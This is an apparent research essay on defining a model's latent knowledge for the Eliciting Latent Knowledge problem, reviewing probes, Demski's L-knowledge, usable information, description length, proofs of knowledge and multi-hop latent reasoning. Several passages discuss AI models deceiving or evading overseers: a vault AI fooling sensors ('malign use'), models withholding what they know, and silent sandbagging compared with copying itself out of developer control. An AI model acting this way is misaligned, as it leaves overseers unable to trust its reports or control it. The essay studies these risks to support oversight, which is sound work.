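We therefore have to choose the function using some questions and test it on others. The result is something like an ordinary probe, and it raises the usual doubts about whether the model uses the information the probe finds and whether the probe tracks truth or human opinion. Under this definition, whether the model knows a single fact also depends on which other facts we group it with. A function might work on new questions about geography but fail on questions about chemistry, so the definition would have to specify which group a question about a stolen diamond belongs to.

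Park and colleagues don't rely on this definition alone. They add a causal score, which measures whether moving the activations in a given direction makes the right answer more likely. For a direction v and a small step ε, they calculate

score = [P(y* | h + εv) − P(y* | h − εv)] / 2ε

Here h is the model's activations for the question without any answer attached. They find candidate directions with a sparse autoencoder and keep those that score above 0.15. The threshold excludes directions that a probe could read but that don't affect the answer, while the definition itself doesn't exclude them. In one of their tests, leaving out the score increased false positives from 12.7% to 24.3% and reduced accuracy from 82.3% to 76.1%. But counting false positives requires already knowing which facts the model lacks.

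They also present a proof that any direction with a high enough score guarantees latent knowledge as they define it. The proof has a gap, because a positive score doesn't ensure that the right answer ever becomes the model's top answer. Pushing along the direction can raise the right answer from 10% to 20% while a wrong answer stays at 60%. The definition also compares activations for questions with answers attached, whereas the score measures how a push changes the model's behaviour on a question with no answer attached.

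A more serious problem for ELK is that the method needs the right answer from the start. Park and colleagues choose candidate features by comparing the right answer's activations with those of the wrong answers, then score the features by their effect on the right answer. They add the resulting direction to the activations and count how often the model gives the right answer. Their abstract reports an average of 84.7%, although the six results in their main comparison average 83.4%. Because the procedure steers the model towards a known answer, a high score doesn't show that the answer came from the model. A useful control would be to run the procedure with a wrong answer in place of the right one. If the model gave that answer nearly as often, the score would be measuring how easily the model can be steered.

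## Knowledge measured by the cost of getting it out

The more work it takes to get a fact out of a model, the less plausible it is that the model knew the fact. Abram Demski built this idea into a definition of knowledge for ELK because he worried that the problem might be unsolvable. ARC wants a method that works even in the worst case, and one of the worst cases it lists is a direct translator that needs an arbitrarily large amount of computation. No training process could find such a translator, so Demski looked for a meaning of "know" that would limit how much an honest reporter has to compute.

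### Three levels

At the most generous of Demski's three levels, the predictor knows everything that anyone could infer from its activity, given unlimited time. If it has registered how a line of dominoes is set up, it also knows how they will fall, even if it never worked that out. Demski objected to the amount of computation this would require, because the reporter would have to simulate the dominoes and everything else in arbitrary detail. He didn't mind crediting the predictor with too much knowledge, since he saw no harm in a reporter telling people more than the predictor knows.

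At the middle level, knowledge includes only what a program can work out from the predictor's activity with little computation. Intuitively, you know something if a version of you that is computationally close to the real one could report it.

At the strictest level, the predictor must also know that it knows. Demski imagined being deluded into thinking that water is made of tiny demons, while making the same predictions about water as a chemist would. A close version of the deluded Demski could answer questions about water correctly, so at the middle level he knows the chemistry, but he doesn't know that he does. Demski thought deception requires the strictest level, because to deceive you a model has to know that a close version of it could tell the truth. If so, it might be possible to eliminate deception without solving the harder versions of ELK, but he had no idea how to formalise this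 level.

### A budget for programs

He did formalise the middle level, provisionally, as L-knowledge. Take some yes-or-no fact X, and a trace, which is a complete record of the predictor's computation in one situation. A program reads the trace and outputs two bits. The first indicates whether the program is giving an answer, and the second is the answer. If the program is K bits long and takes T steps to run, the predictor has L-knowledge of X in that situation when the program answers there, is right in every situation where it answers, and satisfies

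K + log T < L

With logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

The program is allowed to decline to answer because the predictor may know where the diamond is in some situations and not in others. Without this option, the predictor would count as never knowing if the trace failed to determine the answer in even one situation. Judging each situation separately wouldn't work either, because a very short program that always outputs "yes" or another that always outputs "no" would be right about the diamond in any given situation, whatever the predictor knew.

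A program can still cheat by hard-coding the answer for one situation. It could check whether it has been given last Tuesday's trace, answer "gone" if so, and decline otherwise. If 40 bits are enough to pick out that trace, the program needs about 40 bits plus a little overhead, regardless of what the predictor was computing. Every fact about Tuesday therefore counts as known once L is above that level. Demski accepted this, again because overestimating what the predictor knows is safe. It is less acceptable in ARC's success condition, where a reporter would fail for withholding facts that the predictor had never worked out.

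A program that is right 95% of the time does not qualify under this definition, because over infinitely many situations it would be wrong infinitely often. It can qualify only if it detects the cases it would get wrong and gives no answer in them. Demski mentioned a relaxed version that would require only a certain percentage of correct answers, but didn't develop it. Some relaxation seems necessary, because trained networks rarely track anything perfectly.

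With finitely many situations and an unlimited budget, L-knowledge would be the same as knowledge under Halpern and Moses's definition, with the trace as the machine's state. A limited budget removes logical omniscience, but somebody still has to choose the situations, and the definition of L-knowledge still does not allow for false beliefs.

### The encrypted book

Suppose you own a book explaining SuperSort, an imaginary algorithm that sorts lists faster than any real one. Demski says that in a practical sense you know how to write SuperSort, because you can look it up when you need it. You don't know how to write it if your copy is encrypted and you have no key.

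Suppose the key is 128 bits long. One program for reading the book has the key built in, which adds 128 to K and hardly affects the running time. Another tries every possible key until the text makes sense. The search adds little to K beyond the decryption routine, but there are 2¹²⁸ keys to try, so log T rises by about 128. Either way, the encryption adds about 128 to K + log T, plus the length of the decryption routine. If L is just high enough to read the plain book, you know what is in the plain copy but not what is in the encrypted one.

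However, 128 bits is tiny compared with the limit L needed for programs that read neural networks. A linear probe with 4,096 weights of 8 bits each needs 32,768 bits for the weights alone. An L that allows this probe also allows a program that contains a 128-bit key and uses it to decrypt a short message hidden in the activations. The network would then count as knowing the message, even though trying every key at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years.

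We could set a separate limit on T to exclude the search. But if the same key is used every time, the program with the key built in would still qualify because it runs quickly, even though nobody could find that program without already having the key. Demski recognised that L-knowledge guarantees that a translation takes little compute to run once somebody has it, but that finding the translation could still be intractable.

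### Planning with a fact

Christiano replied that, as in ARC's list of signs, the model must be using the fact to get a lower loss. Fewer facts count as known under this criterion than under L-knowledge, because a program that needs little compute can also extract facts that the model does not use. The criterion is neither stricter nor looser than knowing that you know, since a model's behaviour might depend on an estimate of X without the model having any insight into that dependence.

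Christiano also hoped that this requirement would keep the reporter to a manageable size. If the predictor knows only what it uses to lower its loss, the reporter may not need to be more complex than the part of the predictor that lowers the loss, plus an allowance for the complexity of the human's picture of the world. But the requirement excludes anything the predictor has worked out that doesn't affect the footage, such as where the diamond goes after a thief puts a screen in front of the camera.

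Demski separated two ways a vault could go wrong. In "malign use", the AI exploits a fact that people don't know, for example by launching the whole vault into space with the diamond inside while the sensors show nothing unusual. In "malign negligence", a burglar fools the sensors, and the AI understands what is happening but does nothing because the burglary doesn't affect its reward. L-knowledge fits malign negligence well. When we complain that the AI could have taken the burglary into account, we can mean that it would have done so with a small, fast program added.

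For malign use, Demski conjectured, but did not prove, that planning with a fact implies L-knowledge of it for some fairly low L. An AI plans with a fact if it would have acted differently had the fact been different, while achieving similar ends. The conjecture is plausible in simple cases. If a vault bolts the left door when the thief is on the left and the right door when he is on the right, a short program can read his position off the plan. The conjecture is harder to defend if every situation calls for a different plan, because the program then has to work out which details of the plan depend on the thief's position. A proof would be valuable because it would show that a reporter that revealed all the L-knowledge would also reveal anything the AI was using against its overseers.

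### Information for a limited reader

Cryptographers and statisticians have their own ways of taking computation into account, and some of them tolerate error better. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited reader assumed by mutual information with one who can use only a certain family of predictive functions, V. Each function f in V looks at x and assigns a probability, f[x](y), to each possible answer y. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any of these functions can achieve:

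H_V(Y | X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for a reader who doesn't see x. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. V must also let the reader ignore x, so the result is never negative.

Varma's one-time pad example shows the effect of the restriction. Suppose a network stores an encrypted binary digit C in one place and the key B in another, the diamond is present when C and B differ, and all four combinations are equally likely. C and B together determine whether the diamond is present, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear probe can't compute whether two digits differ. It can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If the next layer computes whether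 the digits differ and stores the result as a single activation, the usable information for linear probes at that layer is 1 bit.

Measuring usable information deals with a serious problem for mutual information in the SmartVault. The predictor's activations can't contain more information about the theft than its inputs do, but they can contain more usable information, because computation can create it. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with intercepted encrypted messages, which a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt, but which are almost worthless to a program that understands only ordinary language until someone else decrypts them. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a network can encode something so nonlinearly that the total information is high but the usable information is low.

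An imperfect reader can still extract some information. If the diamond is present half the time and a probe is right in 95% of cases, giving its answer a probability of 0.95 each time, it extracts about 0.71 of the 1 bit. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a pointwise version of this measure, which scores individual cases by comparing the probability of the right answer with and without x. In this example, each correct answer scores log₂(0.95/0.5), or about 0.93 bits, and each wrong one scores log₂(0.05/0.5), or about −3.3 bits.

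The result depends on V, and it isn't obvious whose abilities V should describe. If V covers only what the vault's overseers can do today, the predictor contains no usable information about the theft until somebody solves ELK. Linear probes are a convenient choice, but there is no reason to expect a network to represent everything it knows linearly. The functions that the network's own later layers can compute would be a more principled choice, but specifying them would require understanding a good deal about how those layers work.

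### The length of a message

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, don't fix the reader's abilities in advance. They measure how much a probe has to learn. Imagine a sender who has a model's activations for many words and the correct label for each, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first small batch without compression. Both then train identical probes on that batch and use them to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. With c possible labels and t₁ examples in the first batch, the total is

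code length = t₁ log₂ c − sum of log₂ p(label | activations) over all later examples

where p always comes from a probe trained only on earlier batches. If the activations make the labels easy to learn, the probe predicts well early on and the message is short. Voita and Titov also used a second code that explicitly charges for sending the probe's weights, and the two codes gave similar results.

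They tested this on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's control task, which assigns every word a random label. Sending the labels without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| Activations | Accuracy, parts of speech (%) | Accuracy, random labels (%) | Kilobits, parts of speech | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before any context | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
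| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the message for the random labels was much longer. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real labels in all ten. The code that includes the probe's weights in the message also removed units from the probes during training. It left 33 to 75 units in each hidden layer for parts of speech, compared with 137 to 481 for random labels.

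A short message doesn't show that the model learned anything, however. Voita and Titov also kept ELMo's trained word vectors but gave the layers above them random weights. A probe on the first of these layers still identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained network. The message took 294 kilobits, compared with 192 for the trained network and 462 for the word vectors alone, so even random layers made parts of speech easier to extract. Training nearly always shortened the message across seven tasks. But for deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the second layer's message was slightly longer after training when measured with the code that counts the probe's weights.

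The effort of extracting a fact therefore needs a baseline. For the SmartVault, a sensible baseline would be the effort of extracting the theft directly from the footage and planned actions. If extracting it from the activations takes far less effort, the predictor has probably done some of the computation needed to detect the theft. Code length shares a weakness with any probe that relies on human labels, since the judge's opinion about the diamond might be easier to extract than the truth. The method is still in use, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

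### Proving that a machine knows

In cryptography, a machine sometimes has to prove that it knows a secret, such as a password, without revealing it. Such proofs require a definition of what it means for a machine to know something. Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, build on the idea that a machine knows a secret if it "can be modified" to output it. They make this precise with a knowledge extractor, an efficient algorithm that must produce the secret by querying the machine as many times as it needs.

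One example is a machine, the prover, that claims to know how two diagrams of dots and lines match up. The prover draws a third diagram by shuffling the dots of one of the originals and shows it to a verifier. The verifier picks one of the originals at random and asks how it matches the third. A prover that knows how the originals match can always answer, but one that doesn't can prepare for only one of the two requests, so it succeeds half the time.

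Unlike the verifier, the extractor can rewind the prover. It gets the third diagram and asks how the first original matches it, then rewinds the prover to just before that question and asks how the second original matches it. Neither answer alone reveals the secret, which is how the two originals match, but the two together do.

Some provers convince the verifier only occasionally. Earlier definitions required little or nothing of the extractor in such cases. Bellare and Goldreich require it to succeed always, but allow it more time:

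average number of steps ≤ (a polynomial in the size of the problem) / (p − κ)

Here p is the prover's chance of convincing the verifier, and κ is the chance of success that the definition allows a prover without knowledge. In the example κ is 1/2, so the limit is 50 times higher for a prover that succeeds 51% of the time than for one that always succeeds. This makes knowledge a matter of degree, because the secret may be harder to extract from a less convincing prover.

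Much of this carries over to neural networks. Developers can save a model's state and run it again with different questions, and they can extract a secret the model would refuse to state. They can also read its activations, whereas a knowledge extractor has access only to the prover's messages. But a proof of knowledge needs a verifier with some way to check the claim, and in the SmartVault nobody can check whether the diamond is there. The definition is also uninformative for easy problems, because the extractor can solve them itself. Every machine "knows" the factors of 15 in this sense. Similarly, a powerful enough probe can find an answer that the model never computed.

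In *More on Proofs of Knowledge*, Halevi and Micali (1998) proposed a stricter definition, which also requires that the prover spend comparable amounts of time proving that it knows something and having that knowledge extracted. This requirement is close to Christiano's hope that an honest reporter needn't be much more complex than the predictor.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Developers often get an ability out of a model by fine-tuning it, and it can be hard to tell whether the model already had that ability. A model that has an ability but doesn't show it and a model that lacks it may perform equally badly before fine-tuning and equally well afterwards. Developers can't tell from the kind of training either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can teach a model to do things it would never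 have done by itself, while training by reward can merely make existing behaviour more frequent.

The amount of training needed is better evidence of what a model already knew. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, describes training only a few randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred 16-bit weights hold at most 1,600 bits, which isn't much room for a new skill.

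Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count the information absorbed from the examples instead. As in Voita and Titov's method, a sender transmits the labels while both sides train, but here they train the model itself, not a probe. The measure, excess description length (EDL), is

EDL = bits to send n labels during training − n × bits per label after training

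Suppose we fine-tune two models on 100 yes-or-no questions, and both go from guessing, at 1 bit per label, to 0.1 bits per label. The first model makes the whole improvement after one example, so sending its labels takes 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 bits. At the final rate, 100 labels would take 10 bits, so its EDL is 10.9 − 10 = 0.9 bits. The second model improves steadily and averages 0.55 bits per label, so its EDL is 55 − 10 = 45 bits. It seems that fine-tuning only had to select an ability the first model already had, but had to teach the second model the task.

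Donoway and colleagues try to explain how one example can have such a large effect. Suppose a model is considering 1,024 equally likely rules for a task, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to some question. A "yes" label would remove ten bits of uncertainty about the rule, but it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring, and a "no" would remove almost none. They are wrong to add that a label with little entropy can have high mutual information with the rule, since mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable. In practice the effect is less puzzling, because the answer in a typical example is a piece of text, which can carry many bits.

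In their experiments, the EDL per token fell steadily as they added data if the model already had the ability, but rose at first if it didn't. They also fine-tuned models through small add-ons and measured how much information each trained parameter could absorb before the add-on did noticeably worse than full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for existing abilities and more than 1 bit for new ones.

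The best evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew what the model had learned. They first taught the model to multiply using operator notation, then trained it on a related task. The related task now showed the pattern of an existing ability, and the information threshold fell by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper that uses the same measure, reports that a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance, across several model families and kinds of task.

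A low EDL suggests a hidden ability only when training improves performance a lot. EDL is also low when the labels are random, because there is nothing to learn, and when the model already performed well before training. Donoway and colleagues warn that EDL depends on the training algorithm and that it doesn't measure knowledge in any philosophical sense, since a model may predict labels well without any meaningful representation of the concepts behind them.

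Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, come closer to Demski's definition, because they measure the length of a program. They define the complexity of a task, C(T_δ), as the length of the shortest program that reaches performance δ on it. C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest such program that may also use a model with weights θ. The information that the model contains about the task is the saving:

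I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

A program can adapt the model with compressed training examples, a few new weights or a prompt, all of which count towards its length. The experiments tested school mathematics, translation and following instructions, and programs as short as 151 kilobytes, about 1.2 million bits, were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the smallest model in the experiments, with 3 billion parameters, could hold about 6 billion bits, 5,000 times the length of the 151-kilobyte program.

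The first stage of training, on large amounts of text, made strong performance possible, but getting the best results out of a model typically took a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After further training by the developers, much shorter programs reached the same performance. Whether the model knew how to solve the problems before that further training depends on how long the program can be before the ability stops counting as already present. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't choose a length because they see no principled way to do so. Demski's L has the same problem.

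Nobody can compute these minimum lengths in general, so the experiments only find programs that work. Finding a short program shows that the ability takes little added information to reach, while failing to find one may just mean that the search was poor. It is even harder to establish how much the model shortens the program, because that also depends on the length of the shortest program without the model. Unlike Demski, Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't count running time, so in principle a program that searched through 2¹²⁸ keys could count as short.

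Measuring knowledge by how much fine-tuning it takes to elicit works best for broad abilities, which are too large to fit into a few examples. The answer to whether the diamond is on the pedestal takes only one bit, and a 151-kilobyte program could store the answers to more than a million such questions. Casademunt and colleagues avoided this problem with their censored model by fine-tuning it on honesty examples that contained none of the answers.

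## Conclusions the model could draw but has not drawn

Suppose the predictor has registered that a guard's keycard opened the vault at midnight and that the guard went into hospital that afternoon. Together these facts show that someone else has the card. If no part of the network ever combines them, it is unclear whether the predictor knows about the intruder, even though it has all the information it needs and a reporter with the same two facts could quickly draw the conclusion.

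### Logical omniscience

Halpern and Moses's definition implies that the predictor does know, because a machine knows whatever is true in every world that its state leaves open. Write Kφ for "the machine knows φ", and suppose it knows φ and also knows that φ implies ψ. In every world its state leaves open, φ is true and φ implies ψ, so ψ must be true as well. The machine therefore knows ψ:

(Kφ and K(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ Kψ

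We can repeat this step as often as we like, so by this definition the machine knows everything that follows from what it knows. It also knows all of mathematics, because mathematical truths hold in every world. Someone who has never thought about the number 8,633 would count as knowing that it is 89 × 97.

The result is more absurd for large numbers. If the vault's door had a 600-digit number on it and opened for anyone who typed in the number's two prime factors, every passer-by who understood the lock would count as knowing the code. Much of cryptography relies on attackers being unable to find the two large prime factors of a published number. Halpern and Pucella point out in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that anyone reasoning about such attackers can't treat them as logically omniscient.

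### Explicit belief, awareness and algorithms

*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) separates an agent's explicit beliefs, which it actually holds, from its implicit beliefs, which merely follow from them. The logic evaluates explicit beliefs in situations that can leave a claim undecided or make it both true and false, so an agent can explicitly believe φ and "φ implies ψ" without explicitly believing ψ. The predictor would believe only implicitly that someone else has the guard's card. This is probably the distinction ELK needs, but to apply it to a network we would have to find out which claims the network explicitly represents.

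Fagin and Halpern (1985) proposed in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* that an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. In the version that Halpern and Pucella describe, an agent knows a claim if the claim is true in every world the agent considers possible and the agent is also aware of it. This works well for a network that has no concept of burglary, but less well for the engraved number, because a passer-by can understand multiplication and primes and still not know the factors. We could leave the equation stating those factors off the list of things the passer-by is aware of, but then we would be deciding by hand what the passer-by knows.

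Fagin and Halpern also described an agent as a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs. The clusters may contradict each other, and the agent draws conclusions only within a cluster. The predictor would then know about the keycard in one cluster and the hospital in another, without knowing about the intruder. This seems to describe a network better than a single consistent set of beliefs does. For example, Slocum and colleagues taught a model a false law of gravity, and the model used the law to solve problems but rejected it when criticising a text.

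Algorithmic knowledge takes computation into account directly. The agent has an algorithm that receives a claim and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and it knows the claim if the algorithm returns "Yes". A passer-by with a laptop could not find the factors of the engraved number. But if someone asks whether two given primes are the factors, the laptop can multiply them and return "Yes" almost immediately. The passer-by therefore knows the equation under this definition, but only because the question contained the answer. Similarly, if a developer asks the predictor whether someone other than the guard is using the card, a "yes" might mean that the predictor had already worked this out or that the question prompted it to.

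We would also have to choose the algorithm. For a language model, it could be asking the model for an immediate answer, having it write out its reasoning before answering, or running a reporter that reads its activations. Ordinary answers are inadequate because a model can withhold what it knows, like the one that hides the user's gender. Depending on which of the other algorithms we choose, the same network could count as knowing much more or much less.

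Another repair lets the agent treat impossible worlds as possible, including worlds where the engraved number has different factors. This helps with uncertainty. Someone might reasonably give a large number a one-in-three chance of being prime. But the number is prime in every ordinary world or in none, so the probability that it is prime has to be 1 or 0, even with awareness added. Impossible worlds allow a probability of one third, but then the probabilities of a claim and its negation no longer have to add up to 1.

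These logics are too flexible to settle what a particular model knows. Halpern and Pucella review a proof that logics based on awareness, algorithms or impossible worlds can each describe an agent that knows any finite list of claims, provided the agent may consider no ordinary world possible. A plain list of those claims would describe the agent's knowledge just as well. We therefore need experiments to find out which conclusions a network has drawn.

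### Facts that models couldn't reverse

Getting from "A is B" to "B is A" takes almost no reasoning, but language models have often failed to do it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. They wrote 30 facts with the description first and 30 with the name first, and trained the model on 30 paraphrases of each that kept the same order. On the description-first facts, the largest model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. On the name-first facts, it was right 50.0% of the time in the order it had seen and never in reverse.

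The model might have worked out the reversed facts without stating them. To check for this, Berglund and colleagues looked at the probabilities the model assigned to different names. Given a description, it assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one, so there was no sign of the reversed fact there either.

The gap was smaller for real facts. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not answer who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt.

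Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists after training on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) because most facts appear so rarely. They got much better results on reversal tasks by training models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases in their normal order.

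"Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" and "Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" are true in the same possible worlds. If we define knowledge by possible worlds, GPT-4 can't know one without knowing the other. It seems more accurate to say that GPT-4 could name Cruise's mother when asked, but not Pfeiffer's son. Likewise, a reporter might be able to say what a certain guard took from the vault, but not who took the diamond.

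### Two facts and no written steps

Other experiments test whether a model can combine two facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on every fact separately. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included a question that required both facts, such as which city Russ's spouse was born in, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. They then tested the models on combined questions about the other 243 pairs.

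All four models did well when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they scored no better than chance, even though they could recall the separate facts.

The order of the layers does not seem to explain the failure. A standard network runs through its layers once, so if it looks up birthplaces in an earlier layer than marriages, it retrieves Hay's name too late to look up where she was born. But if facts ended up in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have done much better than chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the marriages into Llama's lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones. That didn't help, and neither did training the model to represent the intermediate person in its activations.

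The models could combine two invented facts that had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also often combine an invented fact with one from their original training. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial training can therefore make models look worse at combining facts than they are, while memorised answers can make them look better.

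*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a failure can arise. They trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on invented entities and relations. It learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had already served as the second step in some training question. If that fact had appeared only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance. The model had identified the middle entity, the equivalent of Hay, by layer 5. But for facts it had seen only by themselves, the lower layers had always supplied the answer, so the upper layers had learned only to turn it into output and couldn't look up the second fact, the equivalent of Hay's birthplace.

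The researchers then made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four and ran the activations through the network twice. The second pass could now use the lookup learned for the first, and the model succeeded on every kind of test question. Designs that reuse layers this way are called looped transformers.

In the original eight-layer model, a probe could presumably have read the equivalent of Hay from layer 5, and a direct question would have shown that the model knew her birthplace. The model had both facts, but it could not use the first to look up the second without writing something down.

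### What models could do silently by 2026

Some of these limits have since changed considerably. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models succeeded 80% of the time when the intermediate step was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Yao, Du and colleagues, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models to combine two, three or four facts without writing out the intermediate steps. As the number of steps increased, the number of layers the models needed grew linearly and the training data they needed grew exponentially.

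In January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested larger models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age when he died. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of them right, and 34% of the three-step questions. No model did much better than chance on four steps. Gemini's scores were 46% and 18% without the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question. The added numbers are irrelevant to the question, but they give the model more positions at which to compute.

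Subramani reports in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* that, by September, GPT-6 Astra could often manage four or five steps. His question started from a city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model had to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. He then made the question longer by describing the city less and less directly. Both models had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning.

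| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra (% right) | GPT-5.6 Sol (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| Farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Astra surely knows that Einstein was born in Ulm, but having to use that fact cut its accuracy from 62% to 20%, though each figure comes from only 20 or 50 attempts. The 62% came from giving the same weights the same question every time, so it makes more sense to say that Astra drew the conclusion on some runs than that it knows or doesn't know the answer.

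Subramani thinks Astra is a looped transformer. He leans towards thinking that looping helps a lot with hidden reasoning, perhaps because it gives a model several chances to look up stored facts, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. OpenAI instead attributed the improvement to greater intelligence, which he thought explained little. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* still described the details of the architecture as rumours that month.

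Even capable models can have the relevant facts and not apply them. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites recent evidence of models relying on superficial cues when they had the information to reason properly.

Writing out the steps helps because the words the model writes are fed back in at the first layer, so it can use all its layers again to look up the next fact. But a correct answer after a page of reasoning shows only that the model could draw the conclusion. A developer would have to examine the computation that forecast the footage to find out whether the predictor had already drawn it then.

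### Hidden use and neglect

Whether undrawn conclusions matter depends on whether we are worried about an AI that exploits hidden knowledge (Demski's "malign use") or one that neglects knowledge it could have used (Demski's "malign negligence").

An AI that plans around a missing keycard has normally worked out that the card is missing, so a reporter can expose the plan by passing on only the conclusions the AI has drawn. But training can also reward actions that depend on a fact the network never represents as a conclusion. For example, a vault AI might favour plans that route people past a broken camera just because the resulting footage has always scored well.

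The experiments on silent reasoning matter here because overseers can read a model's reasoning steps if it has to write them down. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) takes at most about three steps. He expects an AI to need many more to copy itself out of its developer's control. If he is right, Astra could already do the reasoning for simple sandbagging without writing any of it down.

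In Demski's example, the AI understood the burglary it ignored, whereas the predictor with the keycard has not inferred that there is an intruder. Its overseers would still have just as much reason to complain, since connecting two facts would have been enough to save the diamond. A reporter that passed on only the conclusions the predictor had drawn would not warn them about the intruder.

### Whether the reporter should fill in the missing steps

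Demski saw no harm in a reporter that draws conclusions the predictor did not. Overseers want to know whether the diamond is safe, and they have no reason to reject a warning just because the reporter inferred it. Some inference is unavoidable anyway. If the predictor tracks only coordinates, even the direct translator has to infer from them that the diamond is in a robber's pack.

Extra conclusions are harmless only if they are true. Suppose the reporter combines ten independent claims, and the predictor has a 95% chance of being right about each. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a reporter that just asserted the combined conclusion would often raise false alarms. It would also need to report how confident it is.

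Contradictory beliefs are a worse problem. If a network believes one thing in one context and the opposite in another, no possible world fits both beliefs, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. A reporter that had to state every consequence of the network's beliefs would therefore have to state both that the diamond is there and that it is gone.

There is also no obvious limit on how much the reporter should have to infer. If it must connect two facts, it is hard to say why it needn't connect ten, or factor the number on the door. L-knowledge sets only a loose limit, since running the predictor a million times instead of once adds only about 20 bits, plus a short program to organise the runs. ARC's limit on running time is much stricter in practice.

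It seems best to hold the reporter to separate standards for honesty and usefulness. It is dishonest only if it contradicts or withholds a conclusion that the predictor has drawn or is acting on. Developers can also ask it to use a fixed amount of computation to look for further consequences, and to mark these as its own inferences. If it fails to infer the presence of an intruder within that limit, it is unhelpful but not dishonest. The limit could be higher for a question about a stolen diamond than for one about the weather.

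Developers could use pairs of facts like those about Russ and Hay to check whether a reporter marks its inferences correctly. They would teach the predictor both facts separately and confirm that it can't combine them silently. If the reporter then named the city where Russ's spouse was born and attributed the answer to the predictor, the developers would have good reason to think the reporter had mislabeled its own inference as the predictor's knowledge.

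## Knowledge in the weights and knowledge about the case at hand

A model can learn in training that Russ married Hay and use that fact whenever it comes up. But no training data could have included a theft that happens tonight, so the predictor has to work it out from tonight's footage and planned actions.

A predictor can have either kind of knowledge without the other. It may have learned how thieves loop cameras and still fail to detect that tonight's plan loops one. Or it may work out that the diamond is gone from footage of someone carrying it off, while knowing little about how thefts work.

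In ARC's success condition, Christiano and colleagues ask whether the model knew, when it processed a particular input, that another answer was better. Most definitions of factual knowledge in language models instead concern what a model has learned in general, so we can't assume they fit ELK.

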